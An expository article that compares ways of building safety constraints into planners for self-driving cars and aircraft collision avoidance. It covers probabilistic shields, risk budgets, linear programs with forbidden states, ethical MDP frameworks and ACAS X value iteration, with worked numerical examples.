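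In a model with one other road user, each admissible action lowers the best achievable chance of success by less than 0.0001, and the fallback action doesn't lower it at all. If the turn starts in a state with an admissible action, the total risk over n steps is therefore below n × 0.0001. The restricted learner needs 22.44 steps on average with another car, which gives a limit of about 0.22 per cent, 22 times the intended limit.

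The probability of at least one collision grows with every turn the car makes. Suppose each turn includes one admissible action with a 0.00005 chance of a collision, half of what the threshold allows. After 10,000 turns, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. A car that makes ten such turns a day reaches 10,000 in less than three years.

The simulations are reassuring but can't establish the 0.01 per cent standard either. If a policy has no collisions in 10,000 independent runs, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its collision rate is below about 0.03 per cent. A policy with a collision rate of exactly 0.01 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of completing that many runs without a collision. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, Bouton and colleagues would have needed about 30,000 collision-free runs. They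 acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions.

The runs with random admissible actions don't show that every learner restricted to those actions would be safe. A random policy doesn't favor the riskiest action in each set, but a learner may if that action is also the fastest. A stricter test is to calculate the collision risk of the worst policy that the sets allow. Value iteration can do this by taking the minimum of P over the admissible actions instead of the maximum over all actions. The result would be an upper bound on the collision risk of any learner restricted to these sets, however badly trained.

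The planner estimates probabilities between grid points by averaging those at the surrounding points, and at this level of risk even small errors in the estimates matter. Bouton and colleagues suggest raising the threshold to allow for the error. But the threshold can rise only from 0.9999 to 1, so this works only if the error is no more than 0.0001, a requirement that is hard to meet on a grid with 2-metre steps.

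The simulated road users also behave much as the planner's model predicts. The absence of collisions is therefore evidence that the calculation and the learner work, but little evidence that the planner would be safe around drivers who run a stop sign or look at their phones. Bouton and colleagues note that the result can hold on a real road only if the model is conservative.

### Shields before and after the learner

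Roboticists and computer scientists call a program that filters a learner's actions in this way a *shield*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to reinforcement learning. Its shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. It is meant to interfere as little as possible, so it blocks an action only if it could make a safety violation unavoidable.

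Alshiekh and colleagues treat safety as a game between the car and its surroundings, which the car wins if it can stay safe whatever the surroundings do. Their method is a form of repeated removal that treats the surroundings as an opponent instead of using probabilities. It too may leave the car with no permitted action in heavy traffic.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), working independently of Bouton and colleagues, also allowed some risk. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* compares each action with the safest one available. With its parameter δ set to 0.5, it allows any action with at most twice the lowest achievable risk. Cano Córdoba (2025), in the thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, instead requires an action's probability of safety to be at least a fraction λ of the safest action's.

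The three rules behave quite differently as a situation gets worse:

| Risk of the safest action | Fixed threshold of 0.98 | Twice the lowest risk | 98% of the best safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Below 2% allowed | Only 0% allowed | Up to 2% allowed |
| 1% | Below 2% allowed | Up to 2% allowed | Up to 2.98% allowed |
| 40% | Nothing allowed, so fallback | Up to 80% allowed | Up to 41.2% allowed |

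Both relative rules always leave at least the safest action. But allowing up to twice the lowest risk permits little added risk when the car is safe and much more when it is in danger, which is the opposite of what driving requires. A fixed threshold with a fallback to the safest action seems the best of the three for a car, because it stops trading safety for speed when no action meets the threshold.

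None of these rules limits the total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can violate the safety requirement with high probability, even if the shield allows each one. Cano Córdoba gives an example in which the total risk can come as close to certainty as one likes. In a driving version, a car at a junction can either edge forward, which has a 1 per cent chance of a collision and otherwise leaves it in the same situation, or take an exit with a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision. A relative threshold of 0.99 allows both actions. If the car edges forward 99 times out of 100, it has about a 50 per cent chance of crashing before it leaves. If it edges forward 999 times out of 1,000, the chance is about 91 per cent.

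Jansen and colleagues also look only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in the model build up over longer forecasts. In Pac-Man, their shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent on a small map with one ghost. On a larger map with three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1 to 7 per cent, because ten steps were too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. The AVEthics car that pulled out in front of oncoming traffic also didn't look far enough ahead.

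### A risk budget for the whole trip

To limit the total risk, the planner has to track how much it has used. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds the remaining risk budget to the state. With each action, the learner also chooses what budget to give each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget, and no state may get less than the lowest risk achievable from it.

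Suppose the budget for the road with ten stretches is 2 per cent, and each fast stretch again has a 1 per cent chance of a crash. If the car drives fast on the first stretch, its remaining budget q must satisfy

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99\,q \le 0.02$$

so q is at most about 1.01 per cent. That is enough for one more fast stretch, after which about 0.01 per cent is left and the car can no longer choose to drive fast outright. Its total risk is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent, compared with almost 10 per cent under the fixed threshold.

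Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays within the budget during training and afterwards. They also show that the best policy under their shield comes as close as desired to the best policy that respects the budget, provided the estimates of the lowest achievable risks are accurate enough. These estimates must not be too low, but ordinary value iteration can underestimate the risks if it stops early, so the team uses variants that also provide an upper bound.

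Their method needs a model with known probabilities, and they tested it on small games and grid worlds. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the need for known probabilities by building the shield from a learned model.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show why a shield that tracks only the car's actual journey can't enforce a limit on total risk without sometimes blocking a safe policy. Suppose the car reaches one of two junctions, each with probability one half. At either junction, it can wait without risk or take a gap in traffic with a 2 per cent risk, and the limit for the whole trip is 1 per cent.

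A policy that takes the gap at only one junction has a total risk of 1 per cent, which is within the limit, but taking it at both raises the total to 2 per cent, which is over the limit. When the car reaches the first junction and its policy selects the gap, the shield can't determine which policy the car is following, because it has no information about what the car would have done at the other junction. Allowing the gap at both junctions permits an unsafe policy, while blocking it at either interferes with a safe one. Heck and colleagues prove that this conflict can arise for any limit strictly between 0 and 1.

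They propose several compromises. An *optimistic* shield is based on the assumption that the car behaves as safely as possible everywhere else, so it allows both gaps and breaks the limit. A *pessimistic* shield is based on the worst case and allows neither. A third kind starts with only the safest actions and adds others one by one from a record of past choices, as long as even the worst policy it allows stays within the limit. In the example, it would allow the gap at whichever junction came first in the record and block it at the other.

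This third shield is safe and allows much more than the pessimistic one, but may need a very large record. It must also update only between trips. If it updated during a trip, it could approve the gap at whichever junction the car had just reached, and the total risk would be 2 per cent again.

The risk budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids the need for the missing information by making the learner divide the budget before the car knows which junction it will reach. For example, the learner could assign 2 per cent to one junction and nothing to the other. This is hardly a burden for a planner that calculates its whole policy beforehand.

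### Shields and masks in recent driving systems

Driving researchers often use the term *action masking* for removing actions from a learner's choices in particular states, whether or not the aim is to avoid collisions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) uses a mask in the driving simulator CARLA to prevent sudden jumps in steering, so the car can move its steering by at most two notches per step. The mask sped up learning in the most successful variants, but it sets no limit on the risk of a crash.

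Delavari and colleagues also describe an earlier lane-change planner by Krasowski and colleagues that does remove dangerous actions. It calculates every position that the surrounding vehicles could reach and blocks any lane change that might overlap with one. If every lane change is blocked, the car stays in its lane under adaptive cruise control. The planner had no collisions on a set of recorded motorway traffic. Strict exclusion works there because staying in the lane is usually safe.

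Cano Córdoba tested a shield with a relative threshold on simulated valet parking, with 20 arrangements of pedestrians. The shield controlled only the accelerator and brake. With the shield, an automatic emergency brake was active 8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19 per cent without it. The shield alone also gave a smoother ride than the emergency brake alone. But the results varied widely between runs and did not include a collision count. Cano Córdoba also acknowledges in the thesis that the probabilistic guarantee is weaker and less intuitive than an absolute one.

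*CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, November 2026), a larger system, also applies its limit on collision risk again at every step. A neural network proposes many paths and speeds for the next two seconds. A separate program predicts how other road users will move, using data from the car's own sensors, roadside units and other cars. It then removes every proposal whose predicted collision risk is too high and chooses the remaining one closest to the network's first choice.

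The highest risk the planner accepts corresponds to an observed collision frequency of about 20 per cent. This figure is not directly comparable with Bouton and colleagues' 0.01 per cent, and neither is the risk of the policy that the car actually follows. Li and colleagues calculate the risk if the car carried on without reacting, although it can choose a different action at the next step. Bouton and colleagues calculate the risk if the car acts as safely as possible from then on.

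The system crashed in 17 of 72 deliberately difficult scenarios. When Li and colleagues removed all pedestrians from the car's own sensor data, so that it had to rely on the shared data, the system crashed in 19, while the network without the filter crashed in 50.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) extend the check from single actions to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. Their program learns the probability that every step of a manoeuvre will be safe. In a simulated grid town with pedestrians near a school, the check reduced violations during training by more than 80 per cent compared with two learners that also chose whole manoeuvres but did not check them.

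Their shield makes dangerous manoeuvres less likely instead of removing them. If the learner would otherwise choose two manoeuvres equally often, and their probabilities of safety are 0.9 and 0.5, it still chooses the more dangerous one 36 per cent of the time with the shield. The shield therefore doesn't bound the total risk either, although assessing a whole manoeuvre would help a car decide whether to start a turn.

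A risk budget for the whole left turn would fix the main weakness of the per-action threshold. Dividing the remaining risk into 20 levels would increase the two-car model from about 162,000 states to 3.2 million, which is still manageable. But each turn would start with a new budget, so the designer would have to set it with the car's lifetime in mind. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over 10,000 turns, each turn could have a risk of only about one in a million, a hundred times stricter than the standard of Bouton and colleagues. Confirming this by simulation would take about three million turns without a crash.

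## Forbidden states as constraints in a linear program

A planner can exclude collisions without first working out which actions to remove. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) replaces value iteration with a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. The reward describes the task, a separate constraint describes the ethical rule, and a standard solver finds the best policy that obeys the rule.

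They keep the rule out of the reward because a small change to a reward function can change behaviour a great deal, and because combining lost time and moral violations in a single score requires deciding how much lost time is equivalent to a violation. They also criticise the *ethical governor*, a program that approves or blocks each action before a robot takes it. A governor checks only the immediate step, so it can fail in the same way as one-step removal.

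### Counting actions instead of updating values

The unknowns in the program are *occupancy measures*. The occupancy μ(s,a) is the expected number of times the car takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. In the street with the van, a car that waits until the van leaves is certain to wait once. It waits a second time with probability 0.8, which discounting reduces to 0.72, a third time with a discounted probability of 0.72², and so on. The occupancy for waiting is the sum of these terms, 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.57. Each wait has an expected reward of 1, so the policy is also worth about 3.57, which matches the earlier calculation.

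The value of any policy is a sum of this kind, so the planner can search for the best occupancies directly:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a'}\mu(s',a') = d(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s', \qquad \mu(s,a)\ge 0$$

Here d(s′) is the probability that the car starts in state s′. The equation requires the car to act in each state as often as it starts or arrives there. The planner derives the policy by comparing the occupancies of the actions in each state. If braking has an occupancy of 0.9 in a state and accelerating has 0.1, the car brakes there nine times out of ten.

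In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein also give the dual of this program, in which the unknowns are the values of the states. Its solution is the lowest set of values that are at least as high as the Bellman score of every action. Without an ethical constraint, value iteration converges to the same values. The occupancy version is more convenient here because a rule about what the car may do can be written directly as a constraint on the unknowns.

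### A ban on forbidden states

If F is the set of forbidden states, the constraint is

$$T(f \mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for all } s,\ a \text{ and } f \in F$$

An action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state must have an occupancy of zero. Svegliato and colleagues call this framework *divine command theory*, after the view that an action is wrong if God forbids it. Any absolute prohibition on entering certain states could take this form, whether or not it is religious.

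They offer two other frameworks, which they describe as simplified versions of the theories with the same names. Under *prima facie duties*, the car may neglect duties as long as the expected total penalty stays within a tolerance. Under *virtue ethics*, it may take an action only if a moral exemplar took the same action in the same state.

Suppose the car in the small road example starts at A, and only the collision is forbidden. Let k and b be the occupancies of keeping speed and braking at A, u the occupancy of acting at B, and p and x the occupancies of proceeding and accelerating at C. The balance equations are

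$$k + b = 1, \qquad u = 0.9k, \qquad p + x = 0.9b$$

The planner maximises −k − 3b − 2p. Without the ban, the best solution is k = 1, with a score of −1, and the car drives into the obstruction. The ban sets u and x to zero, because acting at B and accelerating at C both cause a collision. It doesn't directly restrict keeping speed at A, but u = 0.9k, so k must also be zero. The car therefore brakes, giving b = 1, p = 0.9 and a score of −3 − 1.8 = −4.8.

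The linear program finds the same policy as repeated removal, but without the repeated rounds. A car that reaches B must take an action there, and every action is forbidden, so the car cannot go to B. If the car rolled on for ten more steps after B, the balance equations would carry the zero back through all ten.

Svegliato and colleagues define the rule more strictly than the constraint they give the solver. Under the definition, a policy is moral only if, in every state of the model, its action has no chance of leading to a forbidden state. B has no such action, so no policy in the road example would qualify, even one that never reaches B. The constraint applies only to states with positive occupancy, so braking at A satisfies it. A designer should use the constraint, since almost any realistic model of driving contains some states from which a crash is unavoidable.

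But the solution then doesn't specify an action for B, because every action there has zero occupancy. A program that picks the action with the largest occupancy would take the first one in its list. If an error in the model brings the car to B anyway, the car needs a fallback rule.

### The price of morality

To measure what the rule costs, Svegliato and colleagues compare the values of the best policy that obeys it with those of the best policy overall. The *price of morality* is the largest difference in any state:

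$$\psi = \max_s \big|V_{\text{moral}}(s) - V_{\text{unrestricted}}(s)\big|$$

In the road example, the ban reduces the value of A by 3.8 points and of C by 2, and leaves B unchanged, so the maximum loss is 3.8. Nashed and colleagues considered using the mean or median difference but chose the maximum so that averaging would not hide a large loss in a few states. Here the mean would be about 1.9, half the loss from the car's actual starting point.

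The value lost by following the rule also depends on how heavily the designer has already penalized collisions in the reward. If each collision carries a penalty of 5, the unrestricted planner also brakes at A, and the loss falls to zero, while the law-abiding car behaves as before. A small loss can therefore mean either that avoiding collisions sacrifices little reward even without a penalty, or that the reward already penalized collisions enough to prevent them.

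Svegliato and colleagues calculated how much expected reward the constraints took away on three trips through a simulated city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. On each road the car could drive at the limit, 10 miles per hour above it or 10 below it. Pedestrian traffic was heavy with probability 0.2 and otherwise light. The reward depended only on time, and without the constraints the car took the shortest route and sped all the way.

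| Rule | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Forbidden: speeding, and driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Cautious exemplar | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Cautious exemplar who also avoids highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

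The percentages are relative to the value of the unrestricted policy. The speeds would suggest losses of this size, since without the extra 10 miles per hour a mile takes about 13 per cent longer on the highway and 40 per cent longer on a city street.

The second and fifth rows are identical. The cautious exemplar drives at the speed limit when there are few pedestrians and below it when there are many, which is also the fastest that the longer list of forbidden states allows. The two frameworks are named after rival moral theories, but they have the same cost, and probably the same policy, because the designer gave them the same content.

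The forbidden states in these simulations were combinations of speed and pedestrian traffic, and no car could hit anyone. The results therefore measure how much time cars lose by obeying the constraints, but not how many accidents the constraints prevent.

### Seven experts and two ways of writing a rule

Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether developers find constraints easier to use than rewards. They recruited seven planning and robotics experts who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics. The car could speed in light pedestrian traffic, or drive at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. It could never speed in heavy traffic. Each expert had to enforce these requirements twice, in random order, once by changing the reward function and once by filling in the duties framework.

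With the duties framework, all seven experts produced the fastest policy that met the requirements, with exactly one violation on average. Most of the reward-based policies failed. Some were faster but broke the rules more than once, while others broke them less often than allowed and were slower than necessary. The experts needed 24 minutes on average with the framework and 45 minutes with the reward.

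The study had only seven participants, and its task favoured the duties framework. The requirement "at most once on average" limits an expected count, which is exactly the input the framework takes. A fixed penalty tends to give either too many violations or none, as the earlier example with a critical penalty of 10 showed. The study is good evidence that developers should specify such a limit directly rather than through a penalty. It does not compare ways of banning collisions outright, because no participant used the forbidden-state framework.

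### When the program has no solution

A system is *unrealizable* if no policy satisfies its ethical rule. The solver then reports that the problem has no solution and returns no policy.

A strict ban can easily make the linear program infeasible. If the brakes at A fail 1 time in 100, the occupancy of B is 0.9 × (k + 0.01b). The ban requires this to be zero, so k and b must both be zero, but they must also add up to 1. The starting probabilities can cause the same failure. If the designer gives the car a one-in-a-million chance of starting at B, no solution satisfies the ban, and the solver returns nothing, even for A and C. Repeated removal would at least have kept the safe actions in those states.

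Svegliato and colleagues advise a developer in this position to reconsider the system and, if it seems safe, to change the model or the rule. That is sensible at the design stage. But a car that replans every second, like the AVEthics car, may encounter a problem with no solution half a second before a crash, so its designer must supply a fallback in advance.

One option is to solve the linear program again without the ban, this time minimising the expected discounted number of collisions. With the faulty brakes, this number is 0.009 for braking and 0.9 for keeping speed, so the car brakes. At B, where the number is the same for every action, the car still needs a rule like those of AVEthics to choose between them.

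The duties framework can also limit the discounted collision risk of the whole trip, which the per-action threshold in the left-turn planner did not do. If the only duty is to avoid collisions and each collision counts as 1, the tolerance is that limit. With a tolerance of 0.01, braking is allowed at A because its risk there is 0.009.

However, the program then uses the rest of the risk budget. Its best solution keeps speed in about one run in 890, even though this makes a crash certain, because it saves a little time on average and raises the overall risk to exactly 0.01. In the simulated city, the car with the highest tolerance likewise sped on its first road with some probability. A designer who finds a deliberate crash unacceptable can restrict the program to policies that never choose at random, but it is then no longer a linear program and is harder to solve.

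### Planners that always return a policy

A planner that minimises wrongdoing instead of forbidding it can always find a policy. *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ordinary reward with four separate counts: good done, harm done, good undone and harm repaired. The planner first selects the policies that do the least harm, then chooses the one among them that does the most good. The credit for repairing harm is slightly smaller than the penalty for causing it, so the planner has no incentive to do harm and then undo it.

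They did not run any experiments, but they rank three policies in a worked example. If repaired harm earns 90 per cent of full credit, the scores are:

| Policy | Harm done | Harm repaired | Good done | Net harm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1st |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2nd |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3rd |

The red policy does the most good but comes last. With full credit for repairs, blue and green would tie.

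When values conflict, this planner only counts them, because no value outranks another. In a crash, it would choose one death over two bruises if each counted as a single harm. Stojanovski and colleagues leave a ranking of values to future work, and a car would need that ranking before it could use this method.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) deals with conflicts between whole moral theories. For each possible outcome of a policy, the planner records an objection under a theory if, by that theory's standards, another policy could have ended better and there was reason to expect this beforehand. The *non-acceptability* of a policy is the sum of the objections to its outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, and if that value is above zero, the situation is a moral dilemma.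 The designer can also rank the theories, which rules out objections under a lower-ranked theory to a policy that is better under a higher-ranked one.

The method was tested on an old puzzle in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, can steal some from his neighbour Carla. In each ten-minute step without insulin, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying and Carla has a 10 per cent chance.

| Theories | Choice | Non-acceptability |
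|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Both equal, plus an absolute rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |

In the last row, an "absolute" rule is overridden by the other theories because it has the same rank as they do. To exclude an action in this system, the designer has to give the rule against it the highest rank.

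Even then, any chance of a violation counts as a violation, so if the brakes are faulty, a rule against collisions gives no basis for choosing between braking and keeping speed. Repeated removal had the same problem. The choice would then depend on the next theory, and if only time mattered under that theory, the car would keep its speed. Computation is another obstacle. The test had only 286 combinations of state and time, and Kolker and colleagues expect computing time and memory use to grow exponentially, so they recommend the planner for small problems.

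### Conflicts that disappear with foresight

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a learning agent that works from reasons such as "there is a person in the water". The agent is a simulated robot that must deliver a package across a narrow bridge without pushing anyone off, and must rescue anyone who falls in.

A filter blocks actions that would break a prohibition, like the shields for left turns. For a duty to rescue, a separate policy trained for rescues takes control instead. If no available action satisfies both duties, the robot follows a priority that it has learned from a "moral judge", a person or program that corrects its mistakes. If it hasn't learned a priority yet, it chooses at random.

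The judge taught the robot to put rescue first. In 1,000 test runs, it delivered every package and completed a rescue in all 631 runs in which someone fell into the water. The two duties conflicted in 44 runs, and the robot pushed someone off the bridge in each of them.

Dargasz compared it with an agent trained on a single reward, weighted so that moral goals took precedence over the delivery. This agent also delivered every package and made a rescue in all 874 runs that needed one, but it never pushed anyone. It had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the swimmer in time.

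So the 44 conflicts were avoidable. The reason-based robot detected a conflict whenever no single next action satisfied both duties, and it treated the duty to rescue as a duty to follow the fastest route. If the model included how long a swimmer stays afloat, a linear program that forbids pushing as a transition could also find the patient policy, because it compares whole courses of action.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the other agent had learned the timing of this one scene and went to the dangerous spot before anyone fell in, while the judge was not meant to know how long a swimmer had. But a fixed priority also does badly when timing is uncertain. Dargasz started 1,000 runs in the middle of the conflict and gave the swimmer a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step. The robot pushed someone into the water 456 times and completed 761 rescues. When the chance was 30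 per cent, the robot kept the same priority, pushed someone 450 times and completed 413 rescues.

Another test showed the same problem with adding a filter after training. A person permanently blocked one of two bridges, and a robot trained without the filter had learned to use that bridge. When Dargasz switched the filter on, the robot kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and delivered none of 1,000 packages. A robot trained with the filter took the other bridge and delivered all of them.

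### Ranked rules in a benchmark

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests learning agents on 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. Each test strictly ranks a set of rules, for example "do not harm a person with your own hands" above "minimise deaths". When rules conflict, the higher-ranked one takes precedence. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark therefore can't represent a dilemma between two equally strong rules.

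An agent's score runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted average of how well it follows each rule. With two rules and the suggested settings, the weights are 200 and 1. An improvement of one percentage point on the higher rule outweighs the largest possible gain on the lower one, but an improvement of less than half a point does not. The ranking is therefore strict only down to a chosen precision, so the agent doesn't sacrifice the lower rule to reduce negligible risks, as it would under a true lexicographic order.

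Rosen and colleagues report average scores for 14 combinations of a scenario and a ranking:

| Agent | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward minus a weighted moral cost | 0.786 | 0.996 |
| Task reward with a limit on moral cost (CPO) | 0.470 | 0.906 |
| Task reward with a self-adjusting penalty (PPO-Lagrangian) | 0.019 | 0.764 |
| Task reward only | 0.019 | 0.520 |
| Random actions | 0.051 | 0.955 |

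The agent with the hand-weighted penalty came first in all 14 tests. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method for learning under constraints, did worse than random actions in 13 of them. Random actions scored well in some of the tests where direct harm ranked highest, probably because an agent moving at random seldom pushes anyone.

Neither constrained learner was banned from any particular action. Both had to keep one combined moral cost below a limit, and an agent already under the limit gains nothing by reducing the cost further. The penalised agent gains from every reduction, and the benchmark scores it on much the same weighted rules. The results therefore show the risk of combining several rules under one limit and leaving a learner to satisfy it, but they don't contradict the case for constraints. With a known model, a designer can give the linear program a separate constraint for each rule,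 and the solver either satisfies all of them or reports that it can't.

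## Aircraft collision avoidance by value iteration

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing it to succeed TCAS, which large airliners carry today. Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS as a long list of rules. For ACAS X, a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory modelled the encounter as an MDP and computed the best advice with value iteration. The model assigns a penalty to collisions but doesn't exclude them. Regulators in the United States and Europe now permit the airliner version.

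### States, advisories and costs

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a model of one encounter between two aircraft. The state consists of their relative altitude, their two vertical speeds, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the advisory in force. The actions are giving no advisory or giving one of the possible advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". All the advisories concern vertical motion, so the system never issues an advisory to turn.

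The planner receives a large penalty for a *near mid-air collision*, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other (about 150 and 30 metres). It therefore treats a very near miss as if it were a crash. Each advisory has a small penalty, with an extra penalty for reversing its direction or demanding a faster climb or descent. Kochenderfer and colleagues give the order of these penalties but no figures. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that the state has to include the current advisory because the planner could not otherwise penalize a reversal and still satisfy the Markov property.

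*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes the size of a later version. It has 45 relative altitudes, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft and 33 advisory states, which also record whether the pilot seems to be complying. The main table has 38,053,125 points, which implies 41 values for the time. A second table of 698,819 points converts distance, closing speed and direction into that time. The split saves memory, because a single table covering every combination would need 648 billion points. But an error in the estimated time makes the planner read the wrong part of the main table.

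### Working backwards from the collision

Because the time to closest approach counts down, value iteration needs only one pass. It begins at time zero, where the value of every state is known, and works back one step at a time. In 2012 this took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose altitude is divided into blocks, and a collision occurs if both aircraft are in the same block at closest approach. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for each step with an advisory. Without an advisory, our aircraft stays in its block with probability 0.8, rises one block with probability 0.1 and descends one with probability 0.1. After a climb advisory, it rises one block with probability 0.8, rises two with probability 0.1 and stays in its block with probability 0.1.

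If both aircraft are in the same block one step before closest approach, giving no advisory costs 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 and climbing costs 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101. Two steps before, a failed climb still leaves time for another, so the cost of climbing falls to 11.9. Continuing backwards gives:

| Steps before closest approach | Cost of no advisory | Cost of climbing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 101 | Climb |
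| 2 | 81.0 | 11.9 | Climb |
| 3 | 9.74 | 3.08 | Climb |
| 4 | 2.70 | 2.28 | Climb |
| 5 | 2.08 | 2.27 | No advisory |

When the aircraft are on a collision course and five steps away, the planner waits, because they may drift apart on their own and there is still time to climb if they don't. With a collision cost of 10,000, the planner would issue the advisory at five steps and wait only at six.

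The ACAS X logic has a similar delay. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it may be best to wait and see which ends up higher, because an early advisory could be unnecessary or in the wrong direction. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

A climb advisory fails one time in ten, so strict exclusion would leave no action for two aircraft in the same block, as it did for the car with faulty brakes.

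The planner that penalizes collisions may also give no advisory very late in an encounter. In a simplified version where every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, an advisory with less than five seconds left would add its own penalty without changing the outcome, so the best choice in this dilemma state is to give none. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* describes a simplified controller inspired by ACAS X that also gives no advisory this late. The actual ACAS X model assigns some probability to faster responses, so it keeps issuing advisories until later in the encounter than the simplified version does.

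In flight, the onboard computer estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second, as a range of possible states with probabilities. It looks up each advisory's score in those states, interpolating between grid points, and selects the advisory with the best expected score. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) points out that measurement errors make the problem a partially observable MDP, although the designers solve it as an ordinary one. The scores in the table are somewhat optimistic because they are calculated as if the exact state will be known at every later step.

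### Pilots who do not respond as expected

An advisory takes effect only if the pilot follows it. According to FAA figures cited by The Air Current, 65 per cent of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70 per cent with instructions to descend, and fewer comply near the ground. At those rates, no advisory can guarantee safety, and the theorem on sufficient penalties doesn't apply because it assumes that outcomes are certain.

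TCAS assumes that a pilot responds after five seconds with a vertical acceleration one quarter that of gravity. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew followed its TCAS instruction to descend. The other crew had a TCAS instruction to climb but also descended, because an air traffic controller had told it to. Reversing the first crew's instruction would have prevented the collision, but a hard restriction in the TCAS rules did not allow a reversal in that situation. If reversals are penalized instead of forbidden, the planner avoids them in ordinary encounters but can still use one when the alternative is worse.

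For the same reason, the planner shouldn't rely on a single predicted response. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that logic optimised for pilots who always respond in one way can be less safe when pilots respond differently. They therefore include uncertain responses in the model.

Needless alerts are the other reason for using penalties. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that in some situations more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision. About half of the advisories recorded in the United States over several years concerned aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically in good visibility. Without a penalty for alerts, the planner would issue one whenever it reduced the collision risk at all. In the small example, the planner issues an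 alert only if it lowers the risk by more than 1 in 1,000.

Frequent false alarms can also lead to deaths, because pilots learn to ignore the real ones. Suppose that obeying an advisory removes 95 per cent of the risk. If 70 per cent of pilots obey, 33.5 per cent of the original risk remains. If needless alerts reduce compliance to 50 per cent, 52.5 per cent remains. The MDP can't calculate this effect, because it covers a single encounter and pilots lose trust over many. The penalty for alerting has to account for it instead, so setting that penalty involves judging human behaviour as much as convenience.

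A probability threshold like the one in the left-turn planner could also tolerate uncertain pilot behavior. But it would need a separate rule for deciding when a small reduction in risk justifies an interruption, whereas the penalty for alerting already determines this.

### Costs and bans added in flight

The state doesn't include the ground, so the table may recommend a descent when the aircraft is too low to descend safely. Jeannin and colleagues explain that the system sometimes corrects the table's result with *online scores*, which account for the ground and for coordination with other aircraft.

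Like any penalty, an online score excludes an advisory only if it is large enough, and Jeannin and colleagues don't say whether these are.

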